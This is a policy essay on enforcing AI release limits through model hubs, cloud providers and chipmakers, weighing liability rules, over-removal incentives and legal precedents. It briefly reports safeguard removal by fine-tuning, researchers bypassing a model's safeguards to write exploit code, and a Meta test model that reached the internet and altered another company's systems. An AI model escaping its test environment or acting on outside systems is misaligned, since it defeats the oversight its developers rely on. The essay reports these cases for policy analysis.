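# What it would cost openness to enforce AI release limits through hosts, clouds and chipmakers

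## How hosts, clouds and chipmakers could enforce limits on releasing AI models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers set by training the model on large amounts of data, and they determine how it responds to input. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have all published weights. Anthropic keeps its weights on servers it controls and sells access to its models. Publishing weights alone does not make a model open source as programmers have long used the term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it.

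A release limit is a rule or norm against publishing the weights of certain models, usually ones that could help somebody make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. A government can impose the limit only on developers, or it can also enlist intermediaries, the companies that host, run or supply hardware for other people's models. Enlisting intermediaries attracts support because a limit on developers alone leaves a large gap in enforcement.

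### Why one release is enough

When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it, cut off a customer or switch the model off. The developer can do none of this to copies of open weights that others have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button". In a letter opposing restrictions, Microsoft (2026) concedes that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

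Safeguards inside a model are not enough, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples) until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Well-meaning users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune, and standard tests often miss the change. Licences also do little to prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

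A release limit holds only if every capable developer respects it. Suppose ten developers can each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each is 90% likely to keep the weights private. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. With twenty developers it is 12%. Real developers do not decide independently, since they watch their rivals and some answer to the same government, but having more developers still weakens the limit. Özcan and colleagues describe the situation in 2025 this way, with one company free to publish what another considers too dangerous to release.

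Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows that restraint by some developers does little to stop others. Moonshot put the weights of this 2.8-trillion-parameter model online on July 27, 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the evaluator Artificial Analysis scored it about three points behind the strongest closed model on its index. No promise by an American company could have prevented the release. Restraint by the leading developers still delays the open release of frontier capabilities, but only until the least cautious developer catches up. Open models have tended to trail closed ones, by 5 to 22 months on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI.

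### The hub, the cloud and the chipmaker

Between a published model and most of its users stand a few companies, and each has a different view of what is going on.

The hub, a site where users upload and download models, is the enforcement point closest to the model. Hugging Face, the largest, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. A hub has the model file, the uploader's account, the licence, the description and often a note of which older model the new one derives from. It can scan an upload, refuse it, put it behind a request form or delete it. After the download, the hub has no way to monitor what the user does with the model, and it has no power over copies on foreign hubs or peer-to-peer networks. Someone also has to run and test a model to find out what it can do, because having the file is not enough.

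Clouds matter because the strongest models are too big for ordinary machines. Kimi K3's files come to about 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a leading AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least six of them just to load, and most people who want to run it will rent the hardware. How much the cloud company knows about their use depends on what it sells. If it offers K3 in its own catalogue of ready-to-use models, it knows which customers are using K3 and can quickly remove it. If it rents out a bare machine, it knows the account, the payment details, the number of chips and the hours, but ordinarily not what the customer has loaded. Enforcing a limit there would require inspecting customers' machines or vetting the customers themselves. Small models can run without the cloud. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs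 on a laptop.

Chipmakers supply the hardware that clouds and hubs depend on. They know who buys their chips and how many, and they can refuse a sale. But they are the furthest from the model, and ordinarily cannot tell what a chip is computing or where a reseller has sent it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress in December 2026 that he had been unaware of chips going to China through a customer called Megaspeed. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that controls on chips, networking gear and advanced memory can delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier models (FDD, 2025). Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), however, holds that developers now gain a great deal from more efficient algorithms, and that DeepSeek adapted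 to scarce hardware and kept producing competitive open models.

Both can be right, because delay is a modest goal. But withholding chips is a poor way to enforce a release limit. It makes the next model harder to train but does almost nothing about a model already online, which runs on chips already sold. The lawyer Joe Khawam reaches a similar view in Lawfare's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints, the services so widely used that controlling them restricts most users.

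### What the law could demand of them

A legislature that wants an intermediary to help enforce release limits has to decide what the intermediary must have known and done to be penalized.

Under strict liability, the harshest option, the host pays for the harm a model causes even if the host was careful and did not know of the danger. The Trump administration considered a similar rule. Its draft order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*.

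The other extreme is broad immunity, which is roughly what American websites have. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. The service keeps this protection if it leaves harmful material up, and a separate clause protects it when it takes material down in good faith. The immunity has exceptions, notably for federal criminal law and intellectual property. A hub that hosts another party's weights has a plausible claim to immunity. A cloud company that runs the model and returns the answers has a weaker claim, because its machines help produce the text. In either case, Congress could add an exception for dangerous models, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018.

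Notice and takedown lies between these. American copyright law has used it since 1998. A host must remove material promptly after a valid complaint or risk losing its protection from liability. The uploader can object and ask for the material back.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives hosts a broader conditional safe harbour. A host is not liable for illegal content as long as it has no actual knowledge of the content and acts quickly once it does. It must give people a way to report such content and must give uploaders reasons when it removes something. Governments may not oblige it to monitor everything its users post. The Act leaves it to other laws to define what is illegal, so it would not enforce a release limit until another European or national law had made publishing the weights unlawful.

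Unlike these rules, which deal with the material, know-your-customer checks deal with the person, requiring a service to verify who its customers are before serving them, as banks do. Cloud companies already have billing records, so the checks extend their normal business. But they nearly contradict the idea of open weights, which anyone can download. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy forum, objects that export controls on open models would force developers to run such checks and so destroy "the core of open access".

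Trade measures target a particular supplier. Financial sanctions could forbid Americans to deal with a named developer. The Commerce Department's Entity List mainly restricts exports and transfers of controlled goods to that developer, as ComplexDiscovery explains, although Axios reported that officials had considered using it to cut off American access to Chinese models. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not, without another rule, make it illegal for Americans to download Kimi K3. Export controls can also restrict access to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as when a Commerce Department directive in June 2026 led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide.

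### MacCarthy's case for a ban that reaches hosts

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, makes the most direct recent argument for using these companies. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls banning open weights as such "a terrible idea". Ten days earlier, *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argued that Chinese models should go through the same mandatory safety testing as any others.

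He starts from the premise that publishing a model's weights does not make it safer. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and he argues that it would be odd to exempt that version from the tests 1.1 had to take. But testing achieves little if a model that fails can stay on the market, so the government needs the power to ban such models, and a ban requires some way to restrict access.

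MacCarthy responds to the standard objection, which he takes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, that weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. He replies that people say the same of gun laws, and that governments also outlaw copyright infringement and child pornography knowing that some offenders will carry on. He adds that to use a banned model, people would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and "those services can be reached by a US ban." The model would survive underground, he argues, but ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards.

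An economic argument also supports his position. Law often puts a duty on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply, and a handful of hubs and clouds can act on a model faster than a prosecutor can find its users. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues that Washington should abandon export controls that miss their aims, describes firms that provide access to models as often the best positioned to act.

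The practical claim is too strong. Anyone who downloaded a model before it failed its test no longer needs Hugging Face, and a company or government with its own chips can run even a model of K3's size without Amazon. Copyright is the closest of MacCarthy's comparisons, since a pirated film is also a file that is easy to copy, and enforcement has made piracy less convenient without ending it. Removing a model from every mainstream service would prevent most of the harm if the danger comes from thousands of careless or opportunistic users, but it would do less against a few determined people who want to start a pandemic, since they are the most likely to find another copy.

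MacCarthy concedes a large gap, which is that American law does not easily reach offshore facilities, companies and customers. He proposes cooperation, above all with China, on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control, with access to the American market as the inducement. Until that cooperation exists, a ban of this kind would govern only what mainstream American services may offer, though it would still be considerably stronger than a promise among developers.

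### What counts as a cost

Openness is valuable because people can use and adapt a model without asking its maker. A hospital can run one on its own machines and keep its records in the building. A programmer can build a harness, the software around a model that fits it to a particular task. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* notes that the provider of a closed system will build only a limited number of harnesses, whereas anyone can build one for an open model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, does not champion unrestricted release, but he has called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

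Enforcement has a cost to openness when it stops, delays or makes more expensive any lawful and harmless activity of this sort. Such costs include overblocking, where a host removes models the rule was never meant to reach, and the chilling effect, where people give up lawful work because they fear legal trouble. They also include time spent on identity checks and dependence on whichever companies end up deciding what others may run.

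How much openness enforcement appears to sacrifice depends on the comparison. Suppose a hub removes 100 models, 60 of which fall under the release limit and 40 of which do not. Compared with a world that has no limit, the public loses the 40 and every legitimate use of the 60. Compared with a world where the same limit binds developers directly, the 60 don't count as a loss, because their developers had no right to publish them. The loss is then the 40, plus the effects of the checks and caution that enforcement brings. This second comparison is the fairer test of enforcement as a method because it isolates what intermediaries add, though it assumes that the limit itself was wise. If developers were ignoring the limit, critics should also count the removal of the 60 as the policy's intended benefit.

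Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton argued in a 2023 policy brief, later condensed in the journal *Science*, for judging open releases by their marginal risk. ComplexDiscovery summarizes this as the danger that an open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and older tools such as web search. For example, a model that explains how to culture a virus adds little danger if a library book also explains it. The researchers found limited evidence of added danger and preferred capability thresholds and controls at downstream choke points to blanket restrictions.

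By this reasoning, if five equally capable models are online and a hub removes one, it reduces the danger very little, while all the disruption falls on the people who built on that model. However, Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far does not prove safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake when nobody can recall the model. The 2023 evidence is also old. Open models have since come within a few points of the best closed ones, and research on how much danger they add has not kept up.

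### Where American law stands in December 2026

Congress has not passed any limit on releasing AI models. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It directs agencies to build a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models" and sets up a voluntary programme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing.

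The administration has not published the framework for carrying out the order, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the unknowns. Its treatment of released open models is less uncertain. Axios reported that companies can submit closed models for review and that the framework's terms do not restrict open models after release. MacCarthy considers the programme voluntary in name only because companies that decline face the threat of export controls. That threat applies to developers and gives a hub no reason to remove models.

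Three bills would go further. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones:

| Bill | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | Independent verification, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Announced on December 3, 2026 | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
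| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, binding standards, and developer liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three describes duties on developers and mentions none for hubs, clouds or chipmakers. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act likewise speak of safety frameworks, incident reports and transparency from "frontier labs" in their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). An earlier draft behind the FRONTIER Act was even narrower, counting a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold would leave out a small laboratory that publishes a modified version of another developer's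 model.

A law could still cover intermediaries through its definitions. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included a power to suspend a model's "development or deployment", according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. If a final law used that phrase and defined deployment to include offering another company's open model to customers, a cloud company that offers Kimi K3 could be ordered to withdraw it.

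## Why intermediaries facing liability remove more than the law requires

When a company hosts other people's models and is unsure whether one is legal, it can err by keeping an illegal model or removing a legal one. Liability rules normally punish only the first mistake. The uploader of a legal model can rarely win a claim over its removal, because a host's terms of service usually let it delete what it likes, and the model's users have an even weaker claim. Lawyers have predicted since the 1950s that companies in this position will remove too much.

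### The host's threshold and the public's

Let p be the chance that a model is unlawful to host, L the penalty the host pays if it keeps an unlawful model, and b the host's own gain from keeping the model. The expected penalty for keeping it is p × L, so a host that cares only about money removes the model when p × L exceeds b, or when p exceeds b/L.

The public has more at stake than the intermediary, both in the harm a model could do and in the benefit it provides. Let p be the probability that the model is unlawful, H the harm it does if it is, and B the benefit to everyone who uses it. Removal makes sense for the public when p × H > B, that is, when p > B/H.

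An example with invented figures shows how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose a small model earns a hub $50 and the penalty for hosting an unlawful one is $1 million. The hub removes the model if the chance that it is unlawful exceeds 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Suppose also the model is worth $50,000 to its users and an unlawful model would do $10 million of harm. The public would want it removed only if that chance exceeded 0.5%, or one in 200.

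Liability can lead a hub to remove models whose expected benefit to the public exceeds their expected harm. Suppose a hub hosts 1,000 models, each with a 0.1% chance of being unlawful. If the hub expects a penalty of $1,000 and a gain of $50 from hosting each model, it will remove all 1,000, though on average only one is unlawful. The removals prevent $10 million of harm but eliminate $50 million of benefit.

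A host would probably keep a recipe assistant from a well-known university, since it is almost certainly lawful. It would remove a model advertised for making nerve agents, and should. Openness would suffer when hosts removed models that look a little suspicious, such as a protein-design tool, a model fine-tuned to find software bugs, or an upload from an unknown account with a two-line description.

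The hub removes too much whenever its share of the harm is larger than its share of the benefit. In this example, it bears a tenth of the harm through the penalty but receives only a thousandth of the benefit, so it removes too much even though the penalty is far smaller than the harm. Making the hub pay for the full harm, the textbook remedy for pollution, would lower its threshold to 0.0005% and make the problem worse. The two thresholds would match if the penalty were $10,000, or if the hub earned $5,000 from the model.

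Open weights widen the gap between what users gain from a model and what its host earns. Someone who downloads a model once and runs it at home for two years may benefit greatly, while the hub earns nothing after the first day. A cloud company that rents out the machine is paid by the hour, so it has more reason to keep the model available.

A host could investigate instead of guessing, but if removing the model costs it $50, it will pay at most $50 to find out whether it has to. An hour of a lawyer's time costs more than that, and so does testing a model for dangerous abilities, which often gives an uncertain answer. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) reached a similar view in a survey of removal studies by an author who had spent years on removal requests at Google. According to the survey, a company that follows the rule "if in doubt, take it down" may be acting rationally,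 and small companies that cannot afford lawyers are especially likely to follow it.

### The bookseller and "collateral censorship"

The Supreme Court used much the same reasoning in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime to have an obscene book in a bookshop, whether or not the bookseller knew what was in it. The Court reversed the conviction of Eleazar Smith, who had been sentenced to jail under the ordinance. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for books he has not read will stock only the books he has inspected. Customers would then lose lawful books along with the obscene ones, which Brennan called "a censorship affecting the whole public".

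The Court required some knowledge before a state could punish a bookseller, but did not decide how much. In the arithmetic, this requirement makes L zero for any book the seller has no reason to suspect. The constitutional rule would protect a hub only if courts treated publishing weights as speech, but the incentive Brennan described exists either way. It may well be stronger for a hub, because testing a doubtful model takes more work than reading a doubtful novel, which a bookseller can do in an evening.

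Legal scholars later named this problem collateral censorship, a term Michael Meyerson introduced in 1995. In *Free Speech and Hostile Environments* (1999), Jack Balkin used it for cases where the government threatens to hold one private party liable for another's speech, and the threatened party silences the speaker. Balkin did not object to all such liability. A newspaper, for example, can reasonably be held liable for its reporters' work, because it chooses their stories and profits from them.

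Felix Wu argued in *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity* (2011) that excess removal comes from the difference between what a speaker gains from speech and what an intermediary gains from carrying it. By that reasoning, holding the developer liable would suppress fewer lawful models than imposing the same liability on the hub. Facing the same $1 million penalty, a developer who expects $5,000 from having a model online withdraws it when the chance of liability reaches 0.5%, a hundred times the hub's threshold.

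### Pennsylvania's blocking law

A 2002 Pennsylvania law made it a crime for an internet provider to fail to cut off child pornography "accessible through its service" within five business days of official notification. The penalty rose to a $30,000 fine and seven years in prison for a third offence. The law applied even if the provider's only connection to the site was that its customers could reach it. The federal judge who struck down the law in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert*, DuBois (2004), recorded in unusual detail how providers complied.

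The attorney general's office sent about 470 informal notices naming some 376 web addresses, and went to a judge only once. None of the providers had equipment that could filter out individual pages across a whole network, and a Verizon engineer estimated that doing so would cost the company "well into seven figures". Most providers blocked the numerical address of the computer that held the page, or the whole domain name. At the time, at least half of all domain names shared a numerical address with 50 or more others.

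Laura Blain ran the website of a community centre in rural Pennsylvania. In July 2003 the site became unavailable to customers of her own internet provider, and she spent more than a week working out why. Nobody had told her that the provider had blocked an address her site shared with a targeted page and, by a later count, more than 15,000 other sites.

DuBois put the total at about 1,190,000 innocent sites blocked, or more than 3,000 for every address the state had targeted. The figure excludes more than 500,000 sites on a Spanish hosting service that Verizon blocked separately. Both sides accepted that the underlying database was a rough approximation, and nobody had inspected all the sites, so DuBois wrote only that most of them were probably free of child pornography. The average also greatly overstates the damage done by a typical notice, because two numerical addresses that Comcast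 blocked account for about 673,000 of the sites.

Removing a model from a hub would not cause the kind of overblocking behind the 1.19 million figure. DuBois found that a host can delete material from its own servers without affecting anything else, and Hugging Face could likewise delete one model without affecting other uploads. The figure is a better guide to what could happen if a government ordered internet providers to block a foreign hub that refused to remove a model.

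The providers' motives are more relevant to hubs. Providers could have asked the site's own host to delete only the page at issue. The attorney general's staff tried this with hosting services more than 70 times, and it worked every time. AOL would not rely on it, because its criminal liability would then have depended on a company it did not control. Providers also left blocks in place long after the reason for them had gone. By December 2003, 45 of the sites that AOL and Comcast had blocked no longer existed.

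Only WorldCom insisted on a court order, and it complied once it had one. DuBois explained that a provider has "little incentive to challenge the suppression of a web site" that is not its customer. But AOL objected when a notice would have cut its subscribers off from hundreds of thousands of sites, and the state let it leave two large hosting services unblocked. AOL's objection is consistent with the same incentives, since a provider loses more by blocking a popular service.

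Pennsylvania argued that it was not responsible for the lawful sites that providers blocked, because the providers had chosen the crude methods. Judge DuBois rejected this because a reasonable company facing those penalties could well choose the same methods. He also found no evidence that the law had reduced child abuse. If a state penalized hubs for hosting dangerous models and then blamed them for removing too much, a court could reject its argument for the same reason.

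### Takedown notices

Copyright provides much more data, because Google and other companies deposit the removal requests they receive in a public archive called Lumen. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) took a random sample from a six-month set of more than 108 million requests, most of them about Google's web search, and had researchers check the sample by hand. The sample contained 1,800 requests, according to a summary of a related article, *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015).

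Nearly 30% of the takedown requests were of questionable validity. In 4% of requests, the material to be removed did not match the work it had supposedly copied, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Another 15% did not clearly identify the work or the material, and about 7% raised a question of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reported that Google acted on 97.5% of requests. If that rate applied to the sample, Google granted at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable. Those removals weren't necessarily wrongful, since some of the material may have infringed copyright anyway.

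The same researchers separately examined requests about Google's image search and found serious questions about 70% of them. One person had sent 53% of the requests, all of them probably invalid. Without hers, the share with serious questions falls to about 36%, which is still higher than for web search. Automation is therefore not the only source of error. Karaganis told TorrentFreak that human senders were worse on average. The problem with automated sending is its volume, which makes it hard for anyone to look at the material. Google paid for part of the research and has an interest in showing that it receives bad requests, but Urban and colleagues state that it neither directed the work nor reviewed the results before publication.

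Direct experiments avoid having to judge other people's claims. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom opened accounts with ten internet providers and posted a famous 19th-century political essay that was long out of copyright. It then complained to each provider under another name that the essay infringed copyright. Seven providers removed it.

Other studies in the Stanford survey are more encouraging. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied 9,890 web addresses on Israel's national domain that people had asked Google to remove from search under American copyright law. Two-thirds of the requests actually concerned someone's reputation, and most of those came from a single abusive sender. But among the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% probably targeted lawful material. Error rates evidently depend a great deal on who is complaining. Two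 caveats in the survey are that many of the researchers cared especially about free expression, and that there is little data on the opposite failure, when companies leave illegal material online after a complaint.

Appeals correct some mistakes. Among people in a French government survey who had had an upload blocked by a platform, 58% challenged the latest block and 56% of those challenges succeeded, so complaints reversed about a third of the blocks. American services told Urban and colleagues that the US equivalent, the counter notice, was impractical and seldom used. When Jon Penney put hypothetical cases to 1,296 people in 2019, only 34% said they would contest a removal they thought was wrong.

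These rates may not apply to AI. Most of the services that Urban and colleagues surveyed still received few enough notices for people to review them, and a model hub might be in that position. But its reviewers would have a harder job than checking a copyright complaint by comparing two photographs, because they would need a laboratory to assess a complaint that a model helps people make pathogens. Rivals might also misuse the complaint system. In a 2006 study of copyright removals at Google, 55% of the notices involved disputes between competitors.

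### The 48-hour rule

The 2025 TAKE IT DOWN Act goes further than copyright law. It covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can penalize a platform that doesn't comply. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune from liability, and the Act gives the person who posted it no counter-notice process.

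Almost every part of this design favours removal. A platform can be penalised for keeping an image but not for deleting one, and the deadline leaves little time to investigate. That may still be right for these images, which do severe harm within hours. Few of the pictures a platform removes by mistake will have been worth much to the public, so B is low and the proper threshold is low too. Thousands of people can depend on a useful AI model, so mistaken removals under the same deadline would do more harm. The duty has applied for only about six months, compared with 28 years for copyright, and it covers images rather than the models that generate them.

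### The order that shut off two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic had to decide within hours how to obey an order that covered only some of its users. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

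On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Lawfare explained that, legally, the government had required a licence to export the models to any foreign person. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says the United States had applied export controls to chips before, but never to an AI model.

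The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration.

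The order did not forbid Americans to use either model. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer.

The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He also said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Public access to Fable returned on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding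 and debugging. Lawful users therefore still faced some disruption after the controls were lifted.

Pennsylvania had earlier asked internet providers to block pages only for subscribers in the state, but AOL could not separate those subscribers from the rest and applied its blocks to its entire global network. In both cases, the companies could not tell whom the rule covered, so they also denied service to people it did not cover.

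Unlike an indifferent host, Anthropic had a lot to gain from restoring the models, which it had built and earned money from. It still complied more broadly than the order required, because many of its users were foreign and breaking export law can bring criminal penalties. Its stake in the models did give it strong reason to protest and to work on a solution for 18 days. A hub that received the same order about a stranger's model would have far less reason to do either.

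These were also closed models running on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the shutdown worked and the company could reverse it. The same order against an open model would have forced a hub to either check the nationality of everyone who downloaded the model or delete the file, and existing copies would have kept working.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the shutdown not to depend on American AI. They point to GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released the next day, and to other developers who advertised freedom from export controls. Z.ai could not have built its model in a day, though companies could have changed their marketing that quickly. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June, according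 to Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Most of that period came before the shutdown order, so the drop is weak evidence of the order's effect.

### When a hub removes too little

A hub whose business depends on open models has good reasons to keep them. Developers upload to it because everyone else does, and they may move to a competitor if it deletes models on slight suspicion. b should include that loss, which the $50 in the first example leaves out. If removing a well-known model would cost the hub $10,000 in lost business, its threshold rises to 1%, and it will keep some models that the public would be better off without.

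Weak enforcement has a larger effect. In the example, every unlawful model brought a penalty. If the authorities notice only one in 1,000, the expected penalty for hosting one falls from $1 million to $1,000, and the hub will host a model with up to a 5% chance of being unlawful.

The host's threshold for removing a model depends on its own gain and penalty, not on the size of the harm, H, which matters most for the models that release limits are meant to stop. If a model could help cause a $10 billion disaster, the public would want it removed once the chance reached 0.0005%, but a host facing a $1 million penalty would keep it until the chance reached 0.005%. Raising the penalty helps only up to the value of what the host owns, because it cannot pay more than that.

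| Illustrative case | Hub removes above | Public would want removal above |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| Removal costs the hub $10,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Authorities penalize one unlawful model in 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Unlawful model does $10 billion of harm | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

A single penalty can therefore lead the same hub to delete harmless models that look odd and keep a catastrophic one that looks ordinary. Over-removal is more likely where the possible harm is moderate, the law is vague and the authorities are active. Anyone who thinks a few models could kill millions of people has reason to worry more about under-removal, and to accept many mistaken removals to avoid it.

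Under a notice-and-takedown safe harbour, a host faces no liability until it learns of a problem, so liability gives it no reason to purge suspicious models in advance or to look for dangerous ones. Once a complaint arrives, the host's potential liability jumps, and it tends to do what the complainant asks.

How readily an intermediary removes lawful material may depend on what the complainant must do by law. Oxford researchers once posted a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859 and long out of copyright, with one British and one American internet provider, then demanded its removal as a copyright infringement. The British provider took it down without question. The American one first asked for the formal statements that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury.

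## Errors in telling dangerous models from harmless ones

A hub that enforces a release limit has to work out which of its models the limit covers. It can flag a harmless model (a false positive) or pass a dangerous one (a miss). The quick checks that a hub could run on every upload give only weak evidence of danger. Testing what a model can do gives better evidence, but costs too much for more than a few models.

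### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A model is harder to moderate than a photograph because nobody can tell from its weights what it will write when a user asks it for something.

The same ability can be useful or harmful depending on who has it. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the company that patches them and the thief who exploits them, and both use the same file. Posts can be ambiguous too, but a host can usually see who posted what and how others responded, while a model hub sees only the download.

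Later modification makes the judgment harder still. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Since users of an open model can train those safeguards away, a hub has to judge the model by what a competent person could turn it into. By that standard, nearly every strong general model is a little suspicious. The right judgment can also change while the file stays the same, for example when someone writes a better harness for the model.

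### Files, family trees and labels

The simplest test is for a hub to compare the hash of every upload with the hashes of banned files. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file of any size, and two different files practically never produce the same one. The comparison takes very little computation, and it will hardly ever flag a harmless model unless the list of banned files is wrong.

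A list of file hashes is easily defeated because changing a single number in a model file changes its whole hash, and people often alter these files for ordinary reasons, such as compressing a model to fit on a laptop or converting it for different software. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that many popular repositories on Hugging Face offer a model in two formats, an older one called pickle and a safer one called SafeTensors. A list that contained the hash of only one of the two files would miss the other.

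A hub can catch such copies by flagging any model that derives from a listed one. Model pages often name the parent, but uploaders fill in that information themselves, so it may be false. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes an upload labeled as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2. The model should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10.2 kilobytes and contained a malicious command instead of a model. Other malicious uploads were labeled as versions of Llama and MiniLM.

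A hub could compare the weights directly instead of trusting the label, since light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to the original model's. This would miss a new model trained on the banned model's answers, because the two share no weights. Treating every descendant of a banned model as dangerous also produces false positives. For example, somebody may have cut a large banned model down to a small one that only sorts customer emails. Whether a ban should cover the small model is a separate question from whether it is dangerous.

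Searching model cards for keywords is cheaper but cruder. Most models come with a card, a page where the uploader describes the model's purpose and how to use it. A search for "pathogen" or "exploit" would turn up models for designing vaccines and detecting attacks along with dangerous ones. It would miss a powerful general model whose card mentions only coding and customer service, and any model without a card. Ali and Case note that information about models is often incomplete or missing. If alarming words were penalized, honest developers would also write less on their cards, and everyone would know less about their models.

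### Training compute

Several proposals sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. This gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations for a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, so a limit of 10²⁶ would be about 140 times higher.

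A training-compute threshold is a good way to clear models, because most uploads to a hub are small or modify someone else's work, and nearly all of them could pass without further checks. Developers can also work out in advance which side of the threshold they will be on. It is harder for a hub to tell, because a model's file shows how many parameters it has but not how much data it was trained on. The rule also has to specify how to count compute for derivatives. If a fine-tuned copy of Kimi K3 counts only the operations in its own fine-tuning, it falls far below any threshold. If it also counts the operations used to train K3, harmless copies are treated the same way as K3 itself.

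Training compute is becoming a worse way to identify dangerous models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The count includes the later stages of training, according to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement does not rule out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. A threshold of 10²⁶ might therefore still catch the best models while missing others that are nearly as good.

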